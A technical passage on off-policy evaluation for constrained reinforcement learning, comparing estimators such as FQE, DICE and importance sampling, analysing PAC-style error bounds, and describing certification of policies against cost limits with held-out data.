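DICE methods adjust w while a second network searches for the f that most violates the equation. They need recorded tuples and starting states, but not action probabilities. If episodes end, the analyst has to add a final state that repeats forever with zero cost. The typical error is bias, either because the model of w is too simple or because the search over w and f doesn't converge.

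The weight has to correct the mix of states as well as the choice of actions. Weighting only the actions would evaluate the new driver on the old driver's mix of slow and fast bends. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four estimators on three robot benchmarks, including one that weights only the actions and another that multiplies the action weight by a state weight.

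### FQE against its rivals in 2019

Le and colleagues compared FQE with per-decision importance sampling and with the doubly robust and WDR estimators. For each of their two problems, they selected one policy and estimated its constraint cost from random subsets containing 10 to 100 per cent of the recorded transitions, with 30 trials at each size.

On the frozen lake, FQE did about as well as the two doubly robust methods, and its estimates approached the true value as the subsets grew. On the racing car, it was clearly more accurate than all three other methods. Le and colleagues plot these results as curves, without a table of errors.

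The car result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the doubly robust methods relied on a learned model of the images. An autoencoder compressed each state to 32 numbers, and a recurrent network predicted how those numbers would change. Le and colleagues trained this model on a separately collected dataset and say that, despite their best efforts, it did not predict well several steps ahead. They conclude that the model-based part of the two estimates was too inaccurate.

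The corrections could hardly have repaired the model's errors, because once a recorded episode departs from a deterministic target policy, every later correction has a weight of 0 and the estimate is mostly the model's own prediction. The comparison on the car was therefore largely between FQE and a poor model of the pixels. Le and colleagues note that FQE can supply the Q̂ in a doubly robust estimate, but they don't report results for that combination. With so few matching steps, it would probably have given nearly the same answer as FQE alone.

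### Thirty-three methods in eight environments

All three people who introduced FQE worked on the broader study by Voloshin and colleagues, as did Jiang, who had co-written the doubly robust paper. The team tested 33 methods in eight environments, from small graphs to an Atari driving game. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured the true value by running the target policy 10,000 times.

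No method was the most accurate in every experiment. MAGIC with FQE had an error within 10 per cent of the best method's in 30 per cent of experiments, FQE alone in 24 per cent and a distribution-ratio method in 19 per cent. The model-based estimate came that close in 7 per cent of experiments, and per-decision importance sampling in 3 per cent. Averaging the old policy's results, as if the new policy were no different, also did so in 3 per cent.

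The frequencies depend heavily on the conditions:

| Conditions | FQE | WDR with FQE | Distribution ratio | Best importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, similar policies | 41% | 22% | 17% | 5% |
| Short horizon, different policies | 36% | 17% | 30% | 2% |
| Long horizon, similar policies | 50% | 24% | 29% | 0% |
| Long horizon, different policies, deterministic | 16% | 30% | 21% | 9% |
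| Long horizon, different policies, random outcomes | 31% | 0% | 42% | 25% |
| Model too simple for the problem | 0% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Adequate model, poorly estimated action probabilities | 0% | 7% | 0% | 3% |
| Adequate model, well-estimated action probabilities | 8% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

In the first five rows, a table could represent the problem exactly, and FQE did well in most of them. In the sixth row, FQE never ranked near the top because its model lacked necessary information. Estimates that use importance weights did better there, as the bend example suggests.

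The 25 per cent for importance sampling looks surprising for a long horizon and different policies. The figure is for the whole-trajectory version and may partly be an artefact of the error measure. Voloshin and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared true value, so a method that always returns 0 scores 1, and it ranks first if every other method scores above 1. Relying on such a method for a constraint cost would be especially risky, because an estimate of 0 can make a policy that violates the constraint appear to satisfy it.

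They also measured the effects of horizon and policy difference separately. The old policy took a certain action 10 per cent of the time, and the record had 50 episodes of 10 steps each. When the new policy took that action 12.5 per cent of the time, FQE's relative squared error was 0.0018. Extending the episodes to 100 steps raised it to 0.06. When the episodes stayed at 10 steps but the new policy took the action 90 per cent of the time, the relative squared error was 0.66, so a typical error was about 81 per cent of the true value.

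Voloshin and colleagues conclude that policy difference can matter as much as horizon, or more. Of their two harder cases, one had a horizon of 100 steps and the other had a new policy that differed more from the old one. They chose the cases so that the largest possible product of ratios was 9¹⁰ in both, but the average squared weight was only about 2 in the first and 1.2 billion in the second. As these weights would suggest, per-decision importance sampling was accurate in the first case, with an error of 0.0025, and inaccurate in the second, with an error of 0.54. FQE doesn't multiply ratios, but in the second case it had too little data on what the new policy mostly did, because the new policy would take the rare action twice in a row 81 per cent of the time and the old one did so only 1 per cent of the time.

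Their advice follows from these patterns:

- FQE for random environments and large policy differences.
- The distribution-ratio method for long horizons with similar policies, if a good measure of similarity between states is available.
- Per-decision weighted importance sampling for short horizons with similar policies.
- MAGIC with FQE if the model is badly wrong.

When the choice is unclear, they recommend the simpler method. A method can be near the best and still be inaccurate. On the Atari game, with images and 1,000 steps, no regression-based method convincingly beat the plain average of the old policy's results.

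### Accurate values and accurate rankings

Most users of off-policy evaluation want to pick the best of several policies, so they only need to rank them correctly. A threshold test requires accurate values, because underestimating all the policies by the same amount preserves their order but can let them all pass. The multiplier loop also needs accurate values because it adjusts each multiplier by the estimated distance from the threshold. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also distinguishes ranking policies from estimating their values, and notes that deployment may require an absolute measure of quality.

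*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) measures both. Each task has between 10 and 96 policies, and each policy's true value comes from at least 1,000 episodes. Fu and colleagues assumed that the log has no action probabilities, so importance sampling and the doubly robust method had to estimate them.

The benchmark has two parts. In the first, the data cover the tasks well and the policies are learned offline from the same data. FQE and the model-based methods clearly beat importance sampling and the distribution-ratio methods there, in both accuracy and ranking. The model-based methods did much better than in the study by Voloshin and colleagues, perhaps partly because the states were 5 to 67 physical measurements, such as joint positions, whereas several of the earlier environments used images.

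The second part has narrower data and policies trained elsewhere, which is closer to the case where the old drivers broke the limits. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation, fell from 0.69 to 0.25. One version of FQE had the lowest absolute error, but importance sampling and the doubly robust method ranked the policies better. A user who chose an estimator by how well it ranked policies would therefore have picked the wrong one for a threshold test. On the hardest maze tasks, no method had a low absolute error, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

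The direction of the errors also matters. On tasks where another version of FQE did badly, it greatly overestimated the rewards of poor policies. The equivalent error for a constraint is underestimating the cost of a high-cost policy, so the worst policies would be the most likely to pass wrongly. The autoregressive model-based method instead failed by giving all policies similar values, so a threshold test would pass nearly all of them or nearly none.

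### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent medical work shows the same trade-offs on shorter episodes. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) splits estimators' errors on two simulated sepsis benchmarks into bias and variance. Most of the error of ordinary importance sampling was variance on both benchmarks, while most of FQE's error was bias on one. Two DICE methods had about ten times the bias of the paper's own estimator. The paper's explanation is that DICE methods assume an endless process with a stationary distribution, while treatment episodes are finite and change over time. The DICE results also depended heavily on the random seed. The exact margins deserve some caution because the paper proposes a competing estimator, but its explanation would apply equally to drives of fixed length.

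Two other papers aim to improve ratio estimates with ideas also used in FQE. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) fits the ratios without assuming Bellman completeness, and *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrates the weights.

Researchers evaluating treatment policies often report several estimates. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses a model-based estimator, FQE, weighted importance sampling and WDR, because their biases and variances differ. It estimates the clinicians' action probabilities and mixes them with a uniform distribution, which gets 5 per cent of the weight. If there were 25 possible actions, this would keep every probability at or above 0.002 and every single-step importance ratio at or below 500.

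Agreement among the four is only partly reassuring, because WDR contains the FQE estimates and all four use the same record.

Some analysts cap large ratios. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* caps the ratios in its doubly robust estimate, then repeats the analysis without the cap to see whether the result changes. The uncapped run is essential when checking a policy against a limit, because capping the ratios in plain importance sampling can only lower an estimate of nonnegative costs. In the bend example, capping the ratio at 3 lowers the average estimate from 2 metres to 1.4, so the policy that actually exceeds the 1.5-metre limit appears to meet it.

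### Choosing an estimator for a limit

Coverage is the first thing to check, because no formula can make up for driving that is missing from the record. If the new driver takes actions that the old one never took, the only sound remedies are to collect more data or to restrict the new driver to actions the record supports.

If coverage is adequate, the choice of estimator depends next on episode length. When episodes have only a few decisions and the log records the action probabilities, weighted per-decision importance sampling or a doubly robust estimate is a good choice, especially if the recorded state may be incomplete. The average squared weight shows whether the episodes are short enough. If it implies an effective sample of only a few episodes, the analyst should switch to FQE or a model, however many episodes the log contains.

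For long drives, FQE is the best default. If the action probabilities are known and the weights are reasonable, a WDR estimate built on the same Q function is a useful check. For a small set of physical measurements, such as speed and lane position, a learned model is a strong alternative, and it takes less computation when there are many policies to evaluate. Distribution ratios suit processes that run steadily without ending, provided that the estimates agree across several random seeds.

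The evidence is least certain for long drives with camera images. FQE did best on the racing car, but the other estimators were weak, and on the Atari game it was hardly better than the old driver's average. In this case, a single FQE estimate just below the limit is not enough to certify a policy. If a WDR estimate is above the limit, the policy should stay off the road until someone has explained why the two estimates differ.

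## What the PAC-style bounds promise

An estimated braking cost of 9.5 is little evidence that a policy meets a limit of 10 without a bound on the estimate's error. Le and colleagues prove three such bounds, for FQE, FQI and the whole multiplier loop. Each is a PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") bound, which guarantees that if the record is large enough, the error is below a stated amount with probability at least 1 − δ.

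The abstracts of the two published versions describe the purpose of FQE differently. The longer version, which has appendices, proposes the method "to certify constraint satisfaction". The conference version drops that phrase and presents FQE as part of off-policy learning, though its text still makes FQE "ultimately responsible for certifying constraint satisfaction". Whether the theorems support that role depends on the numerical values of their bounds.

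### The theorem for FQE

Theorem 4.2 concerns K rounds of FQE on n recorded transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ γ^(1/2)/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × [ √β_μ (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C̄/(1 − γ)^(1/2) ],

provided that n is at least of the order of

C̄⁴/ε² × ( log(K/δ) + D log(C̄²/ε²) + log D ).

The same bound holds for a constraint cost, with Ḡ in place of C̄. In the proofs, C̄ and Ḡ are the largest possible discounted totals, not the largest costs of a single step.

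The error of a single regression, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted Q_k and the exact Bellman update of Q_{k−1}, taken over the distribution that the recorded steps come from.

D is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the function class is. It is the largest number of state-action pairs for which we can set heights, one per pair, so that the class contains a function for every pattern of passing above some heights and below the others. A linear model with ten features has D = 10. For common neural networks with piecewise-linear activations, Le and colleagues cite a bound of order WL log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. Ignoring the constant, this is about 5.8 million for a small network with 100,000 weights and five layers.

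The inherent Bellman error d measures how far the class is from Bellman completeness. It is the largest distance, over all functions in the class, between a function's Bellman update and the closest member of the class to that update. In the earlier lane example, the model with one number for both states can't represent the difference of 1 between the targets at the edge and centre. With 5 per cent of the record at the edge, d is √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.22. This calculation weights states by how often they occur in the record, as the proof does. The printed definition uses the target policy's distribution instead, which would give a different number.

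Even with unlimited data and rounds, the theorem's error bound is then at least 13, although the cost itself can't exceed 10 and the model's actual error was 0.9.

The last term in the brackets accounts for the error from stopping after K rounds. It contains γ^(K/2) because the proof bounds the squared error, which falls like γ^K, and then takes the square root. The factor in front of the brackets grows with the horizon, from 30 at γ = 0.9 to 995 at γ = 0.99.

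### The coverage coefficient

The remaining quantity, β_μ, measures distribution shift. Let β_μ(m) be the largest ratio between the probability of a state-action pair after m steps and its share of the record. The maximum is over all pairs and over every sequence of m policies that a driver could follow. Then

β_μ = (1 − γ)² Σ m γ^(m−1) β_μ(m), summed over m ≥ 1.

The weights add up to 1, so β_μ is a weighted average of the ratios. For γ = 0.9, the ratios 9 and 10 steps ahead get the most weight. No ratio can be below 1, so the best possible value of β_μ is 1.

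No problem with a choice of actions reaches that ideal. The racing car has 12 actions, so in every state at least one action accounts for a twelfth or less of the recorded choices, and some policy always takes that action. β_μ is therefore at least 12, whatever the record. Le and colleagues show that β_μ is at most LM if no policy visits any state more than L times as often as the record does and the behaviour policy gives every action a probability above 1/M.

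Evaluating one policy does not require coverage of every other policy, so the assumption is stronger than FQE needs, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. They use it because FQI needs a similar one, which lets them use the same coefficient for both.

### How the proof works

The proof first bounds the error of one regression. The regression targets scatter around the exact Bellman update because each recorded step has only one next state. If the function class contains the exact update, the fitted function's squared error on the recorded data is no larger than the exact update's. A uniform bound then extends this result to new steps from the same source. It replaces the infinite class with a finite set of representative functions, whose number grows roughly like (C̄²/ε²)^D. The logarithm of that number is the term with D in the sample requirement.

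The required sample size n grows like 1/ε², whereas earlier analyses of related algorithms needed 1/ε⁴. Halving ε takes about four times as much data instead of sixteen. The theorem's error falls like 1/√n, although in some passages of the longer version the convergence rate is given as 1/n².

The second step follows the errors from round to round. Write e_k for the error of regression k, and (P^π)^j for the average over where policy π takes the car in j steps. Substituting each round into the next gives

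|Q^π − Q_K| ≤ Σ γ^(K−k) (P^π)^(K−k) |e_k| + γ^K (P^π)^K |Q^π − Q₀|,

with the sum running over k = 1, …, K. Later rounds discount earlier errors. With γ = 0.9, the last regression's error counts in full, and an equal error 20 rounds earlier counts for 0.12 of that.

The third step changes the distribution over which the error e_k is averaged. Each regression keeps e_k small on average over the recorded data, but the formula averages it over the situations the target policy encounters while driving. If no situation is more than five times as likely under the target policy as in the recorded data, the mean squared error grows at most fivefold. The coefficient β_μ combines these ratios across all future steps.

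With perfect coverage, the same argument could give a bound of ε/(1 − γ) for the regression errors, which is 10ε when γ = 0.9. The theorem gives 30ε because the proof replaces a sum of the coverage ratios with a looser expression in β_μ.

### A combination lock

Coverage can be very poor even when the policy that collected the data tries every action in every state. Le and colleagues illustrate this with the "combination lock", a chain of N states. Action R moves one state forward, and action L returns to the first state. Only the last state gives a nonzero outcome, taken here to be a cost of 1 per step.

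Suppose the old driver picks L or R with equal probability, and R in the last state stays there. With N = 20, the old driver must choose R 19 times in a row to reach the last state, and spends about one step in 524,000 there. A policy that always chooses R arrives after 19 steps and stays. With γ = 0.9, its true cost is 10 × 0.9^19, or about 1.35.

A record of 94,000 steps would probably contain no visit to the last state. Every recorded cost would be 0, and FQE with a table that starts at zero would return 0. The policy would pass the check for any limit, and more rounds would not change the estimate.

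For this lock, β_μ is about 500,000. The theorem multiplies ε by √β_μ, so the same guarantee requires at least 500,000 times as many transitions as it would with perfect coverage. Adding ten states raises β_μ to about 250 million, even though the problem still has only 30 states and two actions, and the policy that generated the data takes each action half the time in every state.

The racing car may be worse by this measure. Every episode starts at the same point, and the game is deterministic. Among the 12^m possible sequences of m actions, at least one has a probability of 12^(−m) or less under the old driver. If different sequences produce different images, a policy that follows this sequence makes β_μ(m) at least 12^m, which is about 62 billion for ten actions. β_μ is defined over exact states, so it does not account for a network's ability to generalise across the many images that would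 look nearly the same.

### The theorem with numbers in it

The appendix supplies the constants that the main text leaves out. When the class is Bellman complete, d = 0 and the requirement is

n ≥ 24 × 214 × C̄⁴/ε² × ( log(K/δ) + D log(320C̄²/ε²) + log(14e(D + 1)) ).

In an easy case, the discounted total of a cost lies between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, K = 200 rounds, D = 10 and β_μ = 1. Stopping after 200 rounds then adds only 0.005 to the error bound, so nearly all of the bound comes from ε.

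| Transitions | ε | Error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 94,000 | 1.8 | 54 |
| 61 million | 0.1 | 3 |
| 650 million | 0.033 | 1 |
| 86 billion | 0.0033 | 0.1 |

The true cost and any sensible estimate both lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1. The first three rows therefore give no information. The first row has as many transitions as the racing record, but its assumptions are too favorable for that case, because the racing networks were surely far more flexible than D = 10 and their coverage was not perfect. With D at 5.8 million, the second row would need about 31 trillion transitions.

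Some of this is avoidable. Using 10ε instead of 30ε reduces the last row from 86 billion to about 8.4 billion. The fourth power of C̄ is also partly an artefact of the units. If the total can reach 10, a regression error of 1 is the same relative error as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But C̄⁴/ε² is 10,000 on the first scale and 100 on the second, so the formula requires 100 times as much data about the same driving. Dividing all costs by C̄ before applying the theorem removes this discrepancy and makes the requirement proportional to C̄²/ε².

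FQE can be more accurate than these worst-case numbers, which have to hold for every problem that meets the theorem's assumptions, including ones much harder than most drives. In the broader study by Voloshin and colleagues, FQE was accurate with only 50 short episodes when the two policies were similar. A user can't conclude from the theorem that a particular estimate is bad, but at these sample sizes they can't use it to justify approving one either.

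### The theorem for FQI

Theorem 4.3 bounds the loss from learning a policy with FQI, compared with the best policy:

|C* − C(π_K)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)³ × [ √β_μ (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C̄ ].

Here C* is the lowest achievable cost, and d refers to the Bellman optimality operator. The sample requirement has the same form as for FQE, but with γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 1,800 instead of 30. In the easy case, FQI would need about 450 trillion transitions to reduce the regression part of the error to 0.1.

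The factor is larger because errors in Q also change what the learned policy does. Each pass has its own greedy policy, which takes the action with the lowest estimated cost. Errors therefore propagate through a changing sequence of policies, so β_μ has to cover all such sequences. The final policy can then make a slightly wrong choice at every step, and these losses add up over the drive.

### The end-to-end guarantee

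Theorem 4.4 combines these results for the mixture π̂ that the loop returns. It assumes Bellman completeness for both operators and sets V̄ = C̄ + BḠ, where B is the bound on the multipliers. With probability at least 1 − δ, it states for the main cost

C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) + ω + (4 + B)γ/(1 − γ)³ × ( √β_μ ε + 2γ^(K/2) V̄ ),

and for every constraint

G(π̂) ≤ τ + 2(V̄ + ω)/B + Δ,

where Δ is the limit that Theorem 4.2 puts on FQE's error, with d = 0 and V̄ in place of C̄.

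The sample requirement is the earlier one with V̄ in place of C̄ and K(m + 1) in place of K. Extra constraints affect this requirement only through a logarithm, so they require little additional data as long as B stays the same.

The factor for the main cost is looser than necessary. With γ = 0.9 and B = 10, the proof gives a factor of 1,800 for FQI plus 12 × 30 = 360 for FQE, or 2,160 in total, but the theorem uses 12,600.

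The constraint bound has a more serious flaw. Substituting the definition of V̄ gives

2(V̄ + ω)/B = 2Ḡ + 2(C̄ + ω)/B,

which never falls below 2Ḡ, however large B is. Since Ḡ is the largest possible constraint total, every policy already satisfies G(π) ≤ Ḡ. The second inequality therefore holds for the worst driver imaginable, with no data at all. Le and colleagues conclude that the constraints hold approximately when B and K are large and ε is small, but this inequality doesn't show it.

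The proof contains a better bound. Lemma C.2 limits the mixture's estimated excess over any threshold to 2(C̄ + ω)/B, which does shrink as B grows. If the largest estimated excess is v, the worst multipliers give a penalty of Bv. Because the duality gap is at most ω, the average multipliers give a penalty of at least Bv − ω. A policy that meets the limits incurs no penalty, and the mixture's penalised cost can exceed that policy's main cost by at most ω. So Bv is at most 2ω plus the difference between the two main costs, and the lemma follows. The theorem then replaces C̄ with the larger V̄, apparently just to use fewer symbols.

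The table compares the two for C̄ = Ḡ = 1 and ω = 0.1:

| B | Slack in Theorem 4.4 | Slack in Lemma C.2 | V̄⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.22 | 14,641 |
| 22 | 2.10 | 0.10 | about 280,000 |
| 220 | 2.01 | 0.01 | about 2.4 billion |

With the lemma's slack, the guarantee is non-vacuous, but it requires many more samples when B is large. Increasing B from 22 to 220 multiplies the sample requirement by more than 8,500, or by about 92 if the costs are rescaled first.

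Most of this growth is unnecessary for the constraints, because FQE evaluates each constraint cost separately, so its error depends on Ḡ, not V̄. Only FQI uses the combined cost, whose bound grows with B. A corrected constraint guarantee would therefore use the lemma's slack plus the FQE error for a cost bounded by Ḡ. It would still require tens of billions of transitions in the easy case above.

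The lemma also assumes that some policy meets the limits according to the *estimated* costs. This may not hold even if some policy meets the limits on the road. Like the convergence proof, the lemma assumes that FQI finds the exact best response.

### Does the proof cover the loop as it runs?

The proof relies on a regression lemma that assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of a lap are not independent, since one bend leads into the next. The 94,000 steps come from a few thousand trajectories, so the effective number of independent samples could be much smaller.

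The lemma also assumes that the regression targets don't depend on the sample as a whole. Le and colleagues treat Q_{k−1} as fixed when they analyse round k, but the previous round fitted Q_{k−1} to the same transitions. An unusual run of favourable outcomes in the data can then affect both the targets and the fit to them.

A standard way to repair this is to prove the regression bound for all possible targets at once. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) does this by relying on an event that holds uniformly over the targets, which permits reuse of the same data at every step. For FQE with a fixed policy, the previous Q comes from the same class as the new one, so the repair should roughly double the term with D, a modest increase next to the other constants.

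A harder problem is that Theorem 4.2 applies to a policy chosen without looking at the record, while the loop evaluates policies that FQI learned from that record. A search for low estimated cost tends to find policies whose estimates are too low by chance, as does choosing among the loop's finished policies.

A bound that holds for every policy FQI might return would cover this case, but it would have to account for the flexibility of the whole policy class. Evaluating the final policy on separate data is simpler.

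The theorem also omits the number of rounds, T. The logarithm contains K(m + 1), for K regressions on each of m + 1 costs, but the loop repeats these regressions T times. For the constraints, the proof shows that the estimate for one policy, drawn at random from the mixture, is accurate with probability 1 − δ. But the mixture's cost is an average over all T policies, and the guarantee needs all their estimates to be accurate at once. If each of 20 estimates independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 64 per cent.

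Dividing δ by T fixes this omission and adds only log T to the sample requirement's logarithmic terms. For 100 rounds that is 4.6, compared with a total of about 118 in the second row of the table for the easy case. Reusing the data to learn the policy is the more important gap.

### Sharper rates

The theory of off-policy evaluation has advanced a good deal since 2019. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) remark in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that tight bounds were unknown until recently, even for tabular and linear models.

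For linear models, Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, analyse essentially the same regression for episodes of H steps without discounting. They show that its error is about

H² √( (1 + χ²)/N ),

where N is the number of transitions. They also prove that no estimator can do much better in the worst case. Theorem 4.2 allows for a class that is not Bellman complete, through the term with d, but this result assumes completeness for the target policy.

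The restricted divergence χ² replaces the largest ratio between two distributions with a comparison that only functions in the model class can detect:

1 + χ² = max over f of ( average of f under the target policy )² / ( average of f² over the record ).

In the example, fast bends make up half of the new driver's bends and a tenth of the recorded ones, so the largest ratio is 5. With one table entry for each kind of bend, 1 + χ² is 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9, or about 2.8. A model with fewer features can have a much smaller value, because fewer differences between the two sets of bends affect it. Duan and Wang also show how to estimate the mismatch from the recorded features, which nobody can do in general for β_μ.

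With ten features, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, their finite-sample theorem still applies only from about 18 million transitions, even with every coverage constant at its best possible value. At that size, it bounds the error at about 1.1 on a total that can reach 11. This is much tighter than the 2019 bound, which at 61 million transitions was three times the whole range. But the racing record is about 190 times too small for the theorem to apply.

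*Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) extends this kind of analysis beyond linear models. Its main example of the benefit is a pair of normal distributions with the same variance but different means. The ratio of their densities has no upper limit, but their χ²-divergence is finite. If the new driver's speeds at a bend are one standard deviation higher on average than the old driver's, 1 + χ² is e, or about 2.7. One of the paper's error bounds depends only on the distribution shift, not on the reward function, so a problem with limits on both braking and lane distance can use one calculation of the mismatch for both.

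Another line of work removes the Bellman error from the bound. With exact occupancy weights and unlimited data, van der Laan and Kallus bound the error of weighted FQE by a multiple of the distance between the true Q function and the nearest function in the class. For γ = 0.9 and their default weighting, the multiple is about 19.5. Unlike the inherent Bellman error, that distance never grows when the class gets larger. Their guarantee also allows dependent transitions, but when the weights are estimated, the guarantee depends on how well a second model represents the occupancy ratios.

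### When no estimator can succeed

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) shows that some further condition is necessary, whatever the method. Its main theorem assumes that the true Q function is linear in known features and that the record covers all directions of the feature space. Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares works well for a single decision, but over a long horizon any estimator can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

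The earlier example of the car with two speeds and one weight partly illustrates the cause, since FQE diverged there even though the model could represent the right answer. Occupancy weighting fixed that example. The lower bound is a stronger result because no method can solve its hardest problems with a reasonable amount of recorded data.

Off-policy evaluation can still be hard when the data contain whole trajectories instead of isolated steps. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) obtains a positive result when every policy's value function is linear in the features. But it also cites an earlier exponential lower bound for evaluation when only the target policy's value function is known to be linear, even with whole trajectories and good coverage. Van der Laan and Kallus cite a similar result from 2021 for general function classes, which shows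 that standard coverage and a class containing the true value function are not enough.

So an analyst has to assume more about the problem, such as Bellman completeness, a good model of the occupancy ratios, or linear value functions for all policies. The recorded data can sometimes refute these assumptions but can't generally confirm them.

### What a user can do with the bounds

The bounds help in deciding what data to collect and which model to fit. Halving the statistical error takes about four times as many transitions. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the 2019 error factor by 33, so the same guarantee needs over 1,000 times as much data, even with costs rescaled to a total of 1. A limit on the next few seconds of driving is therefore much easier to check than one on a whole lap. If the old driver almost never entered a bend fast, recording more fast bends will help more than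 many more ordinary laps.

To check a threshold, the user needs a number for the error, which requires values for β_μ and d. The coefficient β_μ depends on where policies would take the car, including places the old driver never reached and for which the record has no transitions. Le and colleagues also say that estimating the inherent Bellman error is impossible in general. A richer function class may reduce this error, but it also increases D, and the user can't verify the reduction from the record.

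If a user guesses β_μ = 5 and the true value is 500, the correct error bound is ten times larger than the one the user calculated. A policy with an estimated cost of 9.5 and a calculated error bound of 0.3 would then appear to satisfy a limit of 10, although the theorem allows a true cost as high as 12.5.

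## Issuing the certificate: an upper bound from held-out data

Nobody has to know β_μ or d to issue a certificate. The analyst needs recorded episodes that played no part in learning, and a formula that turns them into an upper bound on each constraint cost. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before learning, fix the costs, the thresholds τ, the accepted error probability δ and the formula for the bound. Split the record at random into a learning part and a test part, keeping each episode whole.
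2. Use the learning part for everything that shapes the policy, including the multipliers and the network settings, and choose one candidate π.
3. For each constraint i, compute from the test part a bound Uᵢ that is at least Gᵢ(π) with probability 1 − δ.
4. Release π if Uᵢ ≤ τᵢ for every i. Otherwise release nothing.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this design with one requirement, a minimum return. It puts a fifth of the episodes in the learning part and the rest in the test part. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

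The probability that the procedure releases a policy that breaks a limit is at most δ. Suppose the candidate breaks the braking limit, so that G₁ > τ₁. The procedure releases it only if U₁ ≤ τ₁. U₁ would then be below the true cost G₁, which happens with probability at most δ.

This argument holds for any number of limits without dividing δ among them, because a candidate that breaks a limit is certified only if it passes the test for that limit. δ does have to be divided if the certificate also includes the bounds, such as "braking at most 0.09 and lane cost at most 0.08", and all the bounds must hold at once. Each of m bounds then gets an error probability of δ/m.

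### The size of the margin

Take a constraint cost between 0 and 1 per episode and a threshold of 0.1, as on the frozen lake. Suppose first that the target policy itself drove the n test episodes. Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = Ĝ + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where b is the largest possible value for one episode. With b = 1, n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.017, so the policy passes if its average cost is at most 0.083. If two constraints share the error, the margin is 0.019.

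The multiplier loop has to allow for this margin. It tends to return a mixture whose cost is right at the limit, and a policy with a true cost of 0.1 would almost never average 0.083 or less. If the loop instead uses a threshold of 0.075, and the policy's true cost is 0.075, the policy passes about 98 per cent of the time (for a cost that is 0 or 1 in each episode).

In a real batch problem, the old driver drove the test episodes, so the analyst multiplies each episode's cost by its importance weight. If weights can reach 100, b is 100 and the margin is 1.7. The bound then exceeds 1 whatever the estimate is, so it can't be used to certify the policy. Bringing the margin back to 0.017 would take 50 million episodes.

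### Why the test data must be fresh

Suppose a gust blows the car off the road on 30 per cent of laps, whatever the driver does. On each lap, the old driver chose once between two actions at random. The camera image differs slightly every time, so a flexible learner that has seen the outcomes can copy the recorded action on every lap that went well and choose the other action on every lap that went badly. On the same record, importance sampling gives the good laps a weight of 2 and the bad laps a weight of 0, so the estimated rate of leaving the road is 0. On new laps, the policy agrees with the old driver about half the time, whether or not there is a gust, and the estimate is about 0.3.

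Testing candidates one after another on the same test part is a milder form of the same mistake. If 14 candidates are all slightly over the limit and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 51 per cent.

Correcting for this adds little to the margin if the engineer fixes the number of attempts in advance and divides δ by it. For 5,000 episodes, the Hoeffding margin rises from 0.017 to 0.024 with 14 attempts and to 0.031 with 1,000. The correction is valid even if the engineer designs each candidate after the previous one has failed, as long as the engineer learns nothing else from the test part. An engineer who also sees the estimated costs can tune the next candidate to the test episodes, and the simplest remedy is then a new test part.

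Thomas and colleagues also propose an incremental algorithm that tests new candidates as more data arrive. They originally bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds by 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds.

The variant they recommend keeps old test episodes in the test part, although earlier test results influenced which policies the algorithm tried next. They expect the resulting bias to be small, but the strict guarantee holds only until the policy first changes.

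### Bounds for heavily weighted episodes

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible value. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance V:

U = Ĝ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

For 5,000 episodes driven by the target policy, with binary costs averaging 0.08, this reduces the margin from 0.017 to 0.012. With weights up to 100, the last term alone is 0.17, which still exceeds the threshold.

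Most weights are far smaller than the largest possible one, so Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2015) replace every weighted return above a cap c with c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true return, and c takes the place of b. They choose c using a twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound from the rest.

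One comparison of four bounds used 100,000 episodes of Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Returns lay between 0 and 1, and the estimate was 0.191. A single weighted return could in principle exceed a billion, although the largest observed was about 316.

| Method | 95 per cent lower bound on the return |
|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
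| Empirical Bernstein without a cap | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

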